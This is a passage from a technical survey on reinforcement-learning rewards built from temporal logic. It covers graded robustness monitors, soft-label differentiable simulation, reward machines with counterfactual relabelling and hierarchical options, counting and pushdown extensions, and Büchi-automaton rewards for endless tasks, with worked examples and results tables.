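The memory is less convincing. The monitor's state changes without regard to the labels, and the registers hold all the information about progress. The definition of the product includes the monitor's state but not the registers, so an agent in the same place may have a running maximum of 0.2 or 0.9 and be unable to tell which. An implementation would have to show the agent the registers too, as SPECTRL does.

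Adalat and Belardinelli compared this monitor with a pass/fail monitor and with each environment's built-in reward in 12 environments, using PPO for continuous control and Q-learning for grids. The scores are averages over all training episodes, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise them. These are seven of the environments.

| Environment | Built-in reward | Pass/fail monitor | Graded monitor |
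|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor beat the pass/fail one in every environment except Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice. The built-in rewards beat the graded monitor in nine of the 12 environments, though some of these rewards use information the agent can't observe.

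The measure of success may favour graded rewards. In Cartpole, for example, it averages how upright the pole is and how close the cart is to its goal, the same two quantities the graded monitor uses. A pass/fail agent is therefore evaluated on partial success that it was never rewarded for during training.

### Gradients through the simulator

The smoothed version of TLTL could show that an arm should have been further left at step 150, but not which earlier actions would have moved it there. A differentiable simulator can supply this missing part. It computes the next state $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$ together with the derivatives of $f$, which show how a small change in a motor's torque would change the robot's position. The chain rule then carries the effect of a change back from a later reward to an earlier action:

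$$\frac{\partial R_T}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\partial R_T}{\partial s_T}\,\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}.$$

An ordinary automaton prevents this calculation because its state changes abruptly. A small movement outside the coffee's radius doesn't change the state, so the derivative is zero. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) makes the labels soft, so that each proposition holds with some probability and the automaton's state becomes a list of weights. If "at the coffee" holds with probability 0.3, then 0.3 of the weight on $u_0$ moves to $u_1$. A slightly closer position might move 0.35, so the derivative is no longer zero.

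The softness of the labels is a compromise. For example, the probability could be $1/(1+e^{-g/w})$, where $g$ is the robustness of the proposition and $w$ sets the softness.

| $w$ | Probability at the centre of the coffee ($g = 0.2$) | Probability 2.0 away ($g = -1.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Sharp labels are fairly accurate near the coffee but give a distant agent almost no gradient. Soft labels give it a useful gradient there but barely distinguish being at the coffee from being near it. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin prove a bound on the difference between the soft and exact rewards, and the designer can tighten this bound by adjusting the labels.

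They report up to twice the returns of methods with ordinary LTL rewards on simulated robots with complex movements and contacts. This method computes each action's effect directly, unlike a policy gradient, but its gradients can vanish or explode over many steps. Some compatible algorithms therefore cut the trajectory into short segments and use a learned value function to estimate the return after each segment, which again requires good value estimates. The approach also needs a simulator with usable derivatives.

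### Signals as events

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses graded STL formulas for the small parts of a task and a reward machine for its overall structure. A formula can define an event, such as "the agent has stayed within 0.2 of the office for five steps". The event triggers a transition in the reward machine, and the transition gives the reward.

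A formula about the next few steps has no final robustness score until those steps are over, so the method keeps an interval that must contain that score. Suppose the agent has five steps to reach the office and the closest it has come so far is 0.3 away. The final score must then lie between −0.3 and 0.2, the value at the office's centre. An event can fire as soon as the lower end is high enough or the upper end is low enough.

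Events can also detect that an agent is stuck, for instance because it has barely moved for some time, and end the episode. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues keep event formulas short because a partial score gives little information about a formula that covers a whole episode. They use long formulas only to evaluate finished episodes. The agent sees the state of the reward machine and can also see the robustness of recent events, but this score may omit something relevant. For example, if the lowest value in the last five steps is −0.3, the agent can't tell whether the bad step is about to leave the window or has just entered it.

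The agents learn with PPO in three environments: a grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, a cart with a pole, and a simulated motorway. The key-and-door task normally gives a reward only when the door opens, so a transition for picking up the key adds an earlier reward.

### Every predicate needs a useful distance

Like TLTL, all these methods depend on good numerical measures for the predicates, and facts such as "the fridge is open" don't have one. The distributed-control experiment gives "the job is done" a fixed positive value when true and a fixed negative value when false, so this predicate can't guide the robots towards doing the job. A separate predicate for the distance to the job guides them.

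Distances that ignore obstacles remain a problem too, and Adalat and Belardinelli often preferred pass/fail labels in grids for this reason. A step-by-step reward makes the problem worse because it rewards every move into a dead end, whereas a grade for the whole trajectory depends only on the best or worst moment. The length of the shortest walkable path would be a better measure, but computing it requires a map, and an agent with a map could simply plan its route.

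### When a higher grade means more failures

In a deterministic environment, a policy with the highest possible robustness satisfies the formula whenever that robustness is positive. When outcomes are random, a policy that fails more often can have higher average robustness, either because it succeeds by large margins, as can happen under TLTL, or because the other policy's failures are rare but severe.

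Suppose an agent already has the coffee and must reach the office. Under one policy, it takes the corridor and ends 0.1 units inside the office 90% of the time, but the other 10% of the time a door is shut and it stops 2.0 units outside. Under the other policy, it takes a slippery ramp and ends 0.1 units inside the office 60% of the time and 0.1 units outside 40% of the time.

| | Corridor | Ramp |
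|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Expected robustness | $0.9(0.1) + 0.1(-2.0) = -0.11$ | $0.6(0.1) + 0.4(-0.1) = 0.02$ |
| Expected robustness, limited to ±0.1 | $0.9(0.1) + 0.1(-0.1) = 0.08$ | $0.6(0.1) + 0.4(-0.1) = 0.02$ |

An agent that maximises expected robustness takes the ramp and fails four times as often. This is reasonable if stopping far from the office is much worse than stopping just outside. But the formula's truth depends only on whether the agent arrives, so the preference for the ramp comes from the designer's choice of distance.

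The higher satisfaction probability of Aksaray and colleagues' robustness agent is consistent with this, because a graded reward can help an agent find a good policy sooner even if the policy that maximises the reward is not the one most likely to succeed.

Limiting the score to ±0.1, as in the last row, restores the right order here. But then an untrained agent that stops 0.5 short of the office gets the same −0.1 as one that stops 3.0 short, so the reward is sparse again for the agents that most need guidance.

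## Reward machines, from 2018

Unlike graded rewards, reward machines don't need a useful distance for every predicate. They use true-or-false propositions and speed up learning by showing the agent how its rewards are computed. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) pointed out that although an agent has to discover how its environment works, somebody wrote the code that computes its rewards. They saw little reason to hide that code from the agent. It would show, for example, that delivering coffee has two stages.

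### The machine and its rewards

A reward machine has a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$ and a set of terminal states $F$, which end the attempt. Its transition function

$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$$

gives the next state for each current state and label, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of propositions and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ the set of all possible labels. Its reward function $\delta_r$ determines what the agent receives. In a simple reward machine, $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ is a number for each state $u$ and label $\sigma$. In the general version, each state outputs a whole reward function $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$, so the reward can also depend on details such as the force a robot applies to its joints.

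The office task needs only a simple machine.

| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee) | contains $d$ | failure, terminal | 0 |
| $u_0$ | contains $c$ but not $d$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | contains neither | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (has coffee) | contains $d$ | failure, terminal | 0 |
| $u_1$ | contains $o$ but not $d$ | $u_2$, terminal | 1 |
| $u_1$ | contains neither | $u_1$ | 0 |

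This is the office automaton with a number attached to each transition, and the pairs $(s,u)$ form the same product MDP as before. An ordinary learner on the product observes only its current machine state and the reward for the step it took. A learner with access to $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ can also look up the next machine state and reward that the same step would have produced from every other machine state.

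A reward machine can also give rewards partway through a task, and the task can continue indefinitely. For instance, a patrol machine can pass through four states as the agent visits locations $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, give a reward of 1 at $D$ and return to its initial state for the next round.

### From formulas to machines

Designers don't have to build these machines by hand. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed the reward machine as a common format for rewards written in many formal languages, including LTLf, past LTL and regular expressions. A learning method for reward machines then works with rewards written in any of these languages.

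As in the 1996 work of Bacchus and colleagues, the designer attaches a reward $r_k$ to each formula $\varphi_k$, and the agent receives it at every step where the formula is true of the trajectory so far. The translation first turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton. It then runs all the automata side by side, so a state of the reward machine is a tuple $(q_1,\dots,q_n)$ with one state from each automaton. The reward for a label $\sigma$ adds up the rewards of the formulas that are now satisfied:

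$$\delta_r\big((q_1,\dots,q_n),\sigma\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\delta_k(q_k,\sigma) \in F_k\big],$$

where $\delta_k$ and $F_k$ are the transition function and accepting states of automaton $k$.

Because the agent is paid at every such step, a formula that stays true after the delivery would pay again and again. Camacho and colleagues therefore write the office task as

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg d \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\big(c \Rightarrow \mathsf{G}(o \Leftrightarrow \mathit{final})\big),$$

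where $\mathit{final}$ is true only at the last step so far. Once the agent has the coffee, it may be in the office only at that last step. The formula is true at the moment of delivery and false from the next step on, so the agent gets its reward once.

The machine can be much larger than the formula. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of an LTLf formula. Camacho and colleagues give the same bound for past LTL, although the simplest algorithm from 1996 needs at most $2^L$ combinations for formulas of total length $L$. They add that translation tools work well in practice.

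Combining formulas is a more common cause of growth, because the sizes of their automata multiply. Ten independent errands with three states each could produce a machine with 59,049 states, or almost six million pairs of cell and machine state in an office of 100 cells.

### Tasks that require counting

If a reward depends only on the current step, a machine with one state is enough. More generally, a reward machine can distinguish histories whenever a finite set of regular expressions can. For example, it can give a reward for every second coffee, a condition that no LTLf formula can express.

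But a reward machine can count only up to a fixed limit. Suppose the agent has to collect an unknown number of letters and then make exactly that many coffees. A machine with ten states must end up in the same state for at least two of the eleven possible letter counts from 0 to 10. From then on, it gives the same rewards in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding counters. A transition can change a counter by a fixed amount and can depend on whether a counter is zero. One counter is enough for the letters and coffees. It goes up by one for each letter and down by one for each coffee, and the agent has made the right number of coffees when the counter returns to zero. With two or more counters, such an automaton can carry out any computation.

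In their version of the office, the agent collects a random number of letters, makes a coffee for each recipient and delivers everything. The counting automaton has two counters and three non-terminal states, however many letters there are. A reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counter values, so it grows with the largest number of letters allowed. A finite machine can still represent the task if attempts have a maximum length, because that also limits the counts. Counters make the task far easier to write down, but the agent still has to learn what to do for every relevant count.

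### Counterfactual experience

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which learns a separate table or neural network for each machine state. Their 2020 paper presents a simpler form of the same idea, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), which uses one table or network for all states.

The agent takes action $a$ in environment state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. The labelling function gives the label $\sigma$ for this step. For every machine state $\bar u$, the learner then looks up the next machine state $\bar u' = \delta_u(\bar u,\sigma)$ and the reward $\bar r$, and makes the usual update:

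$$Q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha\big[\bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\bar u',a') - Q(s,\bar u,a)\big].$$

If $\bar u'$ is terminal, the target is $\bar r$. Each step in the environment yields one update per machine state. Only one of these updates describes what really happened, and the others are counterfactual experience, in which the same movement is relabelled as if the task had been at another stage.

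The failed attempt from the small office example shows what this adds. In that attempt, the agent visited the office before the coffee. Suppose all values start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Step | Value of the move in $u_0$ | Value of the move in $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| start to office | 0 | 0.5 |
| office to cell between | 0 | 0 |
| cell between to coffee | 0 | 0 |
| coffee to decoration | 0 | 0 |

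An agent using ordinary Q-learning would learn nothing from this attempt, but with relabelling it learns that walking into the office from the starting cell would have earned a reward of 1 if it had been carrying coffee.

Suppose the agent's second attempt also ends with it entering the office without coffee, this time from the cell between the office and the coffee. The value of that move in $u_1$ rises to 0.5 as well. On the third attempt, the agent happens to reach the coffee and steps back to the cell between. It has never delivered a coffee, but its table already contains a positive value for entering the office from this cell with coffee. If it takes the action with the highest value, it completes its first delivery.

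An untrained agent on the four-stage errand (coffee to the office, then mail to the office) had to wait 10,000 episodes on average for its first reward. If it reaches the office by chance in one episode out of ten, then with CRM it gets its first relabelled reward after about ten episodes, because every visit to the office counts as delivering the mail in the last machine state. Visits to the mail, the office and the coffee can then propagate the value back through the earlier stages.

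Relabelling does not remove the delay, since the value of a move forty steps before the reward changes only after forty updates in the right order. But the agent can now get these updates from exploring at any stage of the task, whereas without relabelling it had to actually be at the stage each update was for.

### Why the extra updates are valid

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with a table of values converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning. The proof relies on the machine state having no effect on where an action takes the agent, which also allowed Sadigh and colleagues to share observed transitions between automaton states. The observed $s'$ is therefore a fair sample for every machine state, and the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies unchanged. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives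 the same justification for Q-learning with automata in general. The relabelled steps all share the same random outcome, such as a slip, but each step on its own still has the right probabilities.

The method has to be off-policy, because the agent chose its action for the real machine state and might have chosen differently in another. Q-learning and its neural-network versions can use such experience, but a plain policy gradient can't, because it requires actions chosen by the current policy in the state being updated.

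The usefulness of relabelling also depends on what the environment state leaves out. In the office grid, the state contains the agent's position but not whether it has coffee, so every position can occur at either stage. If a full cup slowed the agent down, the state would have to include the cup. Relabelling an empty-handed walk to the office would then produce an update for an agent that has no cup but is at the stage where it has coffee. This combination never occurs, so the update would be valid but useless to an agent that stores its values in a table. A neural network might still generalise from it.

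### One sub-policy per transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), also from the 2020 paper, divides the task instead. For each pair of machine states joined by a transition, it learns a sub-policy, or option, trained only to cause that transition. A high-level policy selects an option, which runs until the machine changes state or the episode ends.

A reward machine for delivering both coffee and mail, which the agent may collect in either order, has four non-terminal states and nine options. Five options move the machine to a new state, such as fetching the mail when the agent already has coffee, and four keep it in the same state. The high-level policy receives the agent's position as input, so it can learn to start with whichever item is closer. In the experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options that stay in the same state and those that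 lead to failure.

An option that should take the machine from $u$ to $v$ receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus $r^+$ when it succeeds, or a penalty $r^-$ when the machine moves to some other state. Every step in the environment updates all the options, so a visit to the office without coffee also trains the option for delivering coffee.

This eases the problem of sparse reward, because each stage has its own bonus. It also shortens the delay, since the high-level policy treats a whole option as a single action, so the forty-step errand becomes four decisions. If the options already work, value reaches the first decision after four successful trips instead of forty.

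The drawback is that each option ignores what comes after it. Suppose the office has two coffee machines, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| | Nearer coffee | Farther coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the coffee | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from there to the office | 12 | 4 |
| Return for the option, with a bonus of 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Return for the whole task | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The option for getting coffee goes to the nearer coffee machine, although the whole trip then takes fifteen steps instead of nine. The high-level policy can't correct this, because both coffee machines cause the same transition and so belong to the same option. More training doesn't help either. CRM avoids the problem because its value for picking up a coffee includes the value of carrying it from that place. A designer could create two options by giving each coffee machine its own state in the reward machine, but would have to know in advance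 that the choice of coffee machine matters.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* calls such a solution recursively optimal, meaning that each sub-policy is the best for its own subtask, given the sub-policies below it. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best that the hierarchy allows for the task as a whole. In this example, it would use the farther coffee machine. The hierarchy permits this better route, so the flaw lies in the option's local reward.

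*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) extends the approach to machines that can call other machines, as a program calls a subroutine. The agent learns options for these calls as well as for single transitions, and the resulting policies are again only recursively optimal.

### Grids and moving balls

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM and HRM with an ordinary learner on the product MDP. The four tasks in the office experiment were delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations, always without breaking a decoration. The agent switched to another task after every episode. CRM and HRM could use each step to learn about all four tasks.

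Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all the tasks optimally and far outperformed ordinary Q-learning. HRM improved faster at first but settled on worse policies. When the agent had to learn only the hardest task, delivering both items, CRM still did best in the end, but its lead over Q-learning was smaller. This is expected, because a single task has fewer machine states to learn about from each step.

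All the agents started with values of 2, more than they could get from a single reward of 1. Such optimistic values lead agents to try actions they haven't tried before, so even the ordinary learner explored more systematically than one whose table starts at zero. This makes the comparison fairer to Q-learning than the worked example above.

The next experiment used a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks. One task, making a bridge, requires getting iron and wood in either order and then using the factory. The longest task has five steps, from getting wood to using an axe. Across ten random maps with six runs each, the gap between the new methods and Q-learning was much larger than in the office experiment. Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity and sparser reward, and call Q-learning alone "hopeless" in this setting. In the 2018 version of the experiment,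 QRM also beat two hierarchical methods, which converged to worse policies.

In the water world, the agent moves around a box of bouncing coloured balls and has to touch them in a certain order. The positions and velocities are continuous, so a neural network replaced the table. CRM did best on the set of ten tasks and also reached better policies on a single task, touching red, green and blue in strict order. On the ten tasks, HRM again learned faster at first and then fell behind. QRM performed about as well as CRM. It used a small network for each machine state, while CRM needed a much wider single network to match it.

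In the water-world experiments, the ordinary learner trained on a batch of 32 stored experiences per environment step, while CRM trained on 32 for every machine state. Some of CRM's advantage may therefore come from training on more experiences per step. A baseline with equally large batches would have separated this effect from that of CRM itself.

### When relabelling helps

The last experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. The agent controls the force at each joint and receives a small penalty for large forces, so the experiments need the general kind of reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed two tasks to show how CRM and HRM differ.

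In one, the cheetah runs back and forth between points $A$ and $B$ for 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap. By the end of training, CRM averaged about nine laps and HRM about six. HRM's options ran towards each point at full speed and overshot it, which is the same flaw as going to the nearest coffee, whereas CRM learned to slow down before turning. The ordinary product learner still did no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

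In the other task, the cheetah runs in one direction past $B$, $C$, $D$ and $E$ to $F$, where it gets a reward of 1,000. The reward machine is a chain of six states. HRM did best, reaching $F$ in fewer than 90 steps. CRM reached $F$ in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

| Task | Product learner | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps between $A$ and $B$ | no better than random | about 9 laps | about 6 laps |
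| Chain from $B$ to $F$ | very sparse reward | 120 steps in some runs, unreliable | under 90 steps |

CRM makes rewards less sparse only if the agent sometimes makes progress on one stage by accident while it is at another. In a simple reward machine, this means that the chance of a reward in at least one machine state,

$$\Pr\big[\,\exists\,\bar u:\ \delta_r(\bar u,\sigma_t) > 0\,\big],$$

has to be higher than the chance of a reward in the real one, $\Pr[\delta_r(u_t,\sigma_t) > 0]$. A cheetah that should be heading for $B$ may well stumble back to $A$, and the same movement counts as progress at the other stage. An office agent often passes the office without coffee.

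In the chain, however, the cheetah can't reach $F$ without first passing all the other points. By the time it gets there, the machine is in its last state, so relabelling adds no reward the agent wouldn't have received anyway. CRM still helped a little, perhaps because each movement taught the agent about the force penalty in all the machine states at once.

HRM works well in the chain because the agent earns a bonus at each point, starting with $B$. The points also all lie in the same direction, so running to each as fast as possible is close to the best way to reach $F$. HRM therefore suits tasks whose stages are hard to complete by accident, but where completing each stage as fast as possible is close to the best way to complete the whole task.

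### The computing cost

For each step, CRM makes one update per machine state, and HRM makes one per machine transition. When an agent learns several tasks, these updates cover the machines for all of them. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these average running times.

| Domain | Tasks | Product learner | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, seconds | one | 2.5 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
| | four | 2.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 |
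| Minecraft-like grid, minutes | one | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| | ten | 1.3 | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| Water world, hours | one | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| | ten | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 |
| HalfCheetah, hours | laps | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| | chain | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The increase in computing time ranges from none on HalfCheetah to a factor of 38 for CRM on the ten Minecraft-like tasks. On a real robot, where every step takes time and wears out the joints, the extra computing would almost always be worthwhile. In a fast simulated grid, an ordinary learner could use that time to take many more steps, so comparing by number of steps makes CRM look better than comparing by computing time would. Extra steps help little, though, if the agent never finds a reward, as on the laps task.

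The updates are mostly independent, so a computer can make them in parallel. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested making only a random subset of the updates after each step when a task has very many stages.

### Relabelling counters, clocks and goals

Bester and colleagues later extended relabelling to counting automata, which have more memory, by going through every combination of machine state and counter values after each step. This preserves convergence for the same reason as in CRM, but the number of updates grows quickly. With three states and two counters that can each take 100 values, one step leads to 30,000 updates. Bester and colleagues suggest limiting the updates to counter values that have already occurred.

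In an experiment with 40 runs, the agent had to visit one symbol some number of times and later visit another symbol equally often. Agents using a counting automaton with relabelling needed fewer steps than agents using CRM with reward machines. Much of this difference arises because the CRM agents needed a separate machine and policy for each number, so they had to learn the same task repeatedly.

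A stack is a more compact form of memory for some tasks. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that must find a treasure in a maze and then return by the same path. Their machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, the agent only needs to know the top symbol, since that is the move it must undo next. A counting automaton can also do this by encoding the path as a number, but that number needs about 1.1 trillion possible values to distinguish all paths of twenty moves.

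The agent that observed only the top of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. An agent with a counting automaton learned it only in the smallest maze, and adding relabelling made it fail there too. Varricchione and colleagues attribute this failure to the exponential number of updates. Their experiment ended episodes after a limit on computing time, and their encoding needed many counter operations per move, so the result partly reflects computing speed. They left a relabelling method for stacks to future work but did adapt HRM. On a delivery task, their hierarchical agents trained with four deliveries per episode and eventually made eight in tests.

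*About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, for tasks where the agent must also decide how long to wait before it acts. Its learner relabels the machine state, the clock values and the waiting time. To limit the number of updates, it tries only clock values close to the real ones, usually within five units, and only waiting times that would allow a transition. Each relabelled step keeps the observed next environment state, so the method assumes that the waiting time doesn't affect that state.

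None of these extensions helps if the agent never reaches its goal. Olivieri and colleagues address this by combining CRM with hindsight experience replay, which changes the goal after the attempt. If a car tries to reach one parking space and ends up somewhere else, the learner stores the attempt a second time, as a successful attempt to reach where it ended up. The neural network receives the goal as an input, so it can use what it learns about one goal to reach another.

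Olivieri and colleagues also extend LTLf so that its propositions can be first-order formulas, such as

$$(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 < 0.03^2$$

for "the car is within 0.03 of the point $(a,b)$". A general-purpose solver checks at each step whether such a formula is true, so the designer doesn't have to program a labelling function for every task. Unlike in TLTL, the inequality gives only true or false, and the agent gets no credit for coming close.

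In the combined method, the learner first copies each trajectory once for every automaton state, as in CRM. It then applies hindsight replay to the real trajectory and the copies. The new goal is the last product state of the trajectory, which consists of the car's physical state and the automaton state.

They tested this on four parking tasks, with 20 runs for each method. In the two easier tasks, the car had to pass one or two checkpoints and then reach a point, and CRM alone did about as well as the best method. The other two tasks also had one or two checkpoints, but the car then had to stop in a particular space facing the right way. CRM alone fell behind on the task with one checkpoint, and only the combination of CRM and hindsight replay learned a successful policy on the task with two. On a simulated robot arm, the combination learned faster on two of three tasks, but no method was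 best throughout.

The parking results fit the pattern from HalfCheetah. A car often drives over a checkpoint by accident, so CRM can use those visits at every stage. The car hardly ever stops in the right space at the right angle by accident, and counting a badly parked car as a success requires changing the goal, not the automaton state.

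## Tasks that never end, from 2018

A car that has parked has finished its task, but a robot that has to keep patrolling two areas never finishes. Its formula is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,A \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,B,$$

which requires infinitely many visits to each area. After a thousand rounds, the robot has not yet satisfied the formula, because it could still stop. After a thousand idle steps it has not violated it either, because it could still start. There is never a moment of success for the designer to reward.

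The designer can reward each round instead, as the patrol reward machine does. But then the robot's return depends on how many rounds it completes and how soon, whereas the formula is true only if the rounds continue forever. A fast, dangerous patrol can therefore have a higher return than a slow, safe one. Since 2018, researchers have looked for ways to reward rounds so that the return favours the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

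### Automata that guess

A Büchi automaton reads an infinite sequence of labels and accepts it if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Some definitions mark transitions rather than states as accepting, which suits the patrol. Its automaton waits for $A$, then for $B$, and then for $A$ again. Only the transition on $B$ is accepting, so each round produces one accepting transition.

Deterministic Büchi automata can't express some LTL formulas, such as $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,y$, "eventually always stay in the yellow zone". Suppose one could express this formula. If the agent stayed in the zone long enough, the automaton would have to reach an accepting state. The agent could then step outside, go back in and wait until the automaton reached an accepting state again. By repeating this forever, the agent would leave the zone infinitely often, which violates the formula, but the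 automaton would still accept.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton gets around this with a guess. It has an initial part without accepting states and an accepting part in which each label leads to exactly one next state. The guess is a jump from the initial part to the accepting part, which the automaton can make from some states without reading a label. Every LTL formula has such an automaton, and the one for $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,y$ has three states.

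```
   anything              yellow                  anything
    +---+                +---+                    +---+
    |   v                |   v                    |   v
    ( 0 ) --- jump ---> (( 1 )) -- not yellow --> ( 2 )
```

In state 0, the agent can go anywhere. Jumping to state 1 is a guess that the agent will stay in the yellow zone from then on. If the agent leaves the zone after that, the automaton moves to state 2 and stays there.

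Suppose the agent crosses the zone at steps 3 and 4, returns at step 8 and stays forever. If it jumps at step 3, it fails at step 5. If it jumps at step 8 or later, the automaton accepts. If it never jumps, the automaton never reaches an accepting state, even though the agent's movements satisfy the formula.

In the product MDP, a jump is an extra action that changes the automaton state but not the environment. The agent has to learn when to take it. As Bozkurt and colleagues explain, an agent that makes a wrong jump can't undo it, but it can choose better in the next episode. The product still supplies all the memory the task requires, so only the reward remains to be chosen.

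### Reaching a target by chance

Sadigh and colleagues had derived their rewards from Rabin automata, with a separate policy for each pair of good and bad states. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed how this can go wrong in a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner and must settle in either neighbouring cell without ever entering the opposite corner. "Go" takes it to the neighbour in its row with probability $p$ and to the neighbour in its column otherwise, while "rest" keeps it where it is.

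The agent always succeeds if it moves once and then stays where it lands. But the Rabin automaton has one pair for each neighbour, so each learned policy settles only in one particular cell. If the agent lands in the other cell, it has to move again and risk entering the forbidden corner. With $p = 0.5$, either policy succeeds only two thirds of the time.

Hahn and colleagues switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata and reduced the endless task to reaching a target. At every accepting transition, the agent moves to an extra target state with probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues. It gets a reward of 1 only at the target, with no discounting.

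An agent that patrols forever is certain to reach the target, because its chance of missing it $n$ times in a row is $\zeta^n$, which shrinks to zero. An agent that makes $k$ accepting transitions and then fails has a chance of $1-\zeta^k$. Let $a$ be a policy's satisfaction probability, $p(\zeta)$ its chance of reaching the target, and $f$ the average number of accepting transitions it makes before it settles into its long-run behaviour. Then

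$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

If $\zeta$ is close enough to 1, the policy most likely to reach the target is therefore also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. How close depends on $f$ and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, and the designer doesn't know either of these when the environment is unknown.

A larger $\zeta$ is safer but delays the reward. The table compares a dead end that contains 20 accepting transitions with an endless patrol.

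| $\zeta$ | Chance that the dead end leads to the target | Average number of rounds before the patrol reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

Hahn and colleagues tested a similar choice with Q-learning. One action led through a chain of accepting transitions to a dead end, and the other led through a chain of non-accepting transitions to a place where the agent could succeed forever. The second action has the higher value in theory for every $\zeta$, but at low values of $\zeta$, Q-learning estimated the two as equal. Their software breaks ties at random, so the agent satisfied the task half the time. At higher values of $\zeta$, it always chose the second action.

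They also ran the method on 21 small models with 3 to 122 environment states, including versions of Sadigh and colleagues' grid and traffic network. A model checker given a full description of each environment confirmed the satisfaction probabilities that the agent had learned.

With $\zeta = 0.99$ and rounds of 20 steps, an agent that patrols perfectly waits 2,000 steps on average for its only reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that the rewards come "very late" and proposed giving the agent a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, while still ending the run there with probability $1-\zeta$. A policy's expected total reward is then exactly $1/(1-\zeta)$ times its chance of reaching the old target, so the ranking of policies does not change.

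The run doesn't have to end, because multiplying all later rewards by $\zeta$ after each accepting transition has the same effect on average. Hahn and colleagues sum up this rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". The patrolling agent now gets its first reward after one round instead of a hundred. Within a round, the reward can still be sparse and delayed, because the agent has to visit both areas before it earns anything.

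### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues had already rewarded every accepting state in 2019, using two discount factors:

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \Gamma(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting},\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For an agent that visits an accepting state, takes $n$ ordinary steps and repeats this forever, the return is

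$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{n}}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this value would be exactly 1, the satisfaction probability. With $\gamma$ below 1, longer rounds have lower values. Bozkurt and colleagues used $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$ in their experiments. At these settings, a patrol with 19 ordinary steps between accepting states has a value of 0.98 and one with 999 has 0.50, although both satisfy the formula with certainty.

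Their theorem therefore requires $\gamma$ to approach 1 much faster than $\gamma_B$ does:

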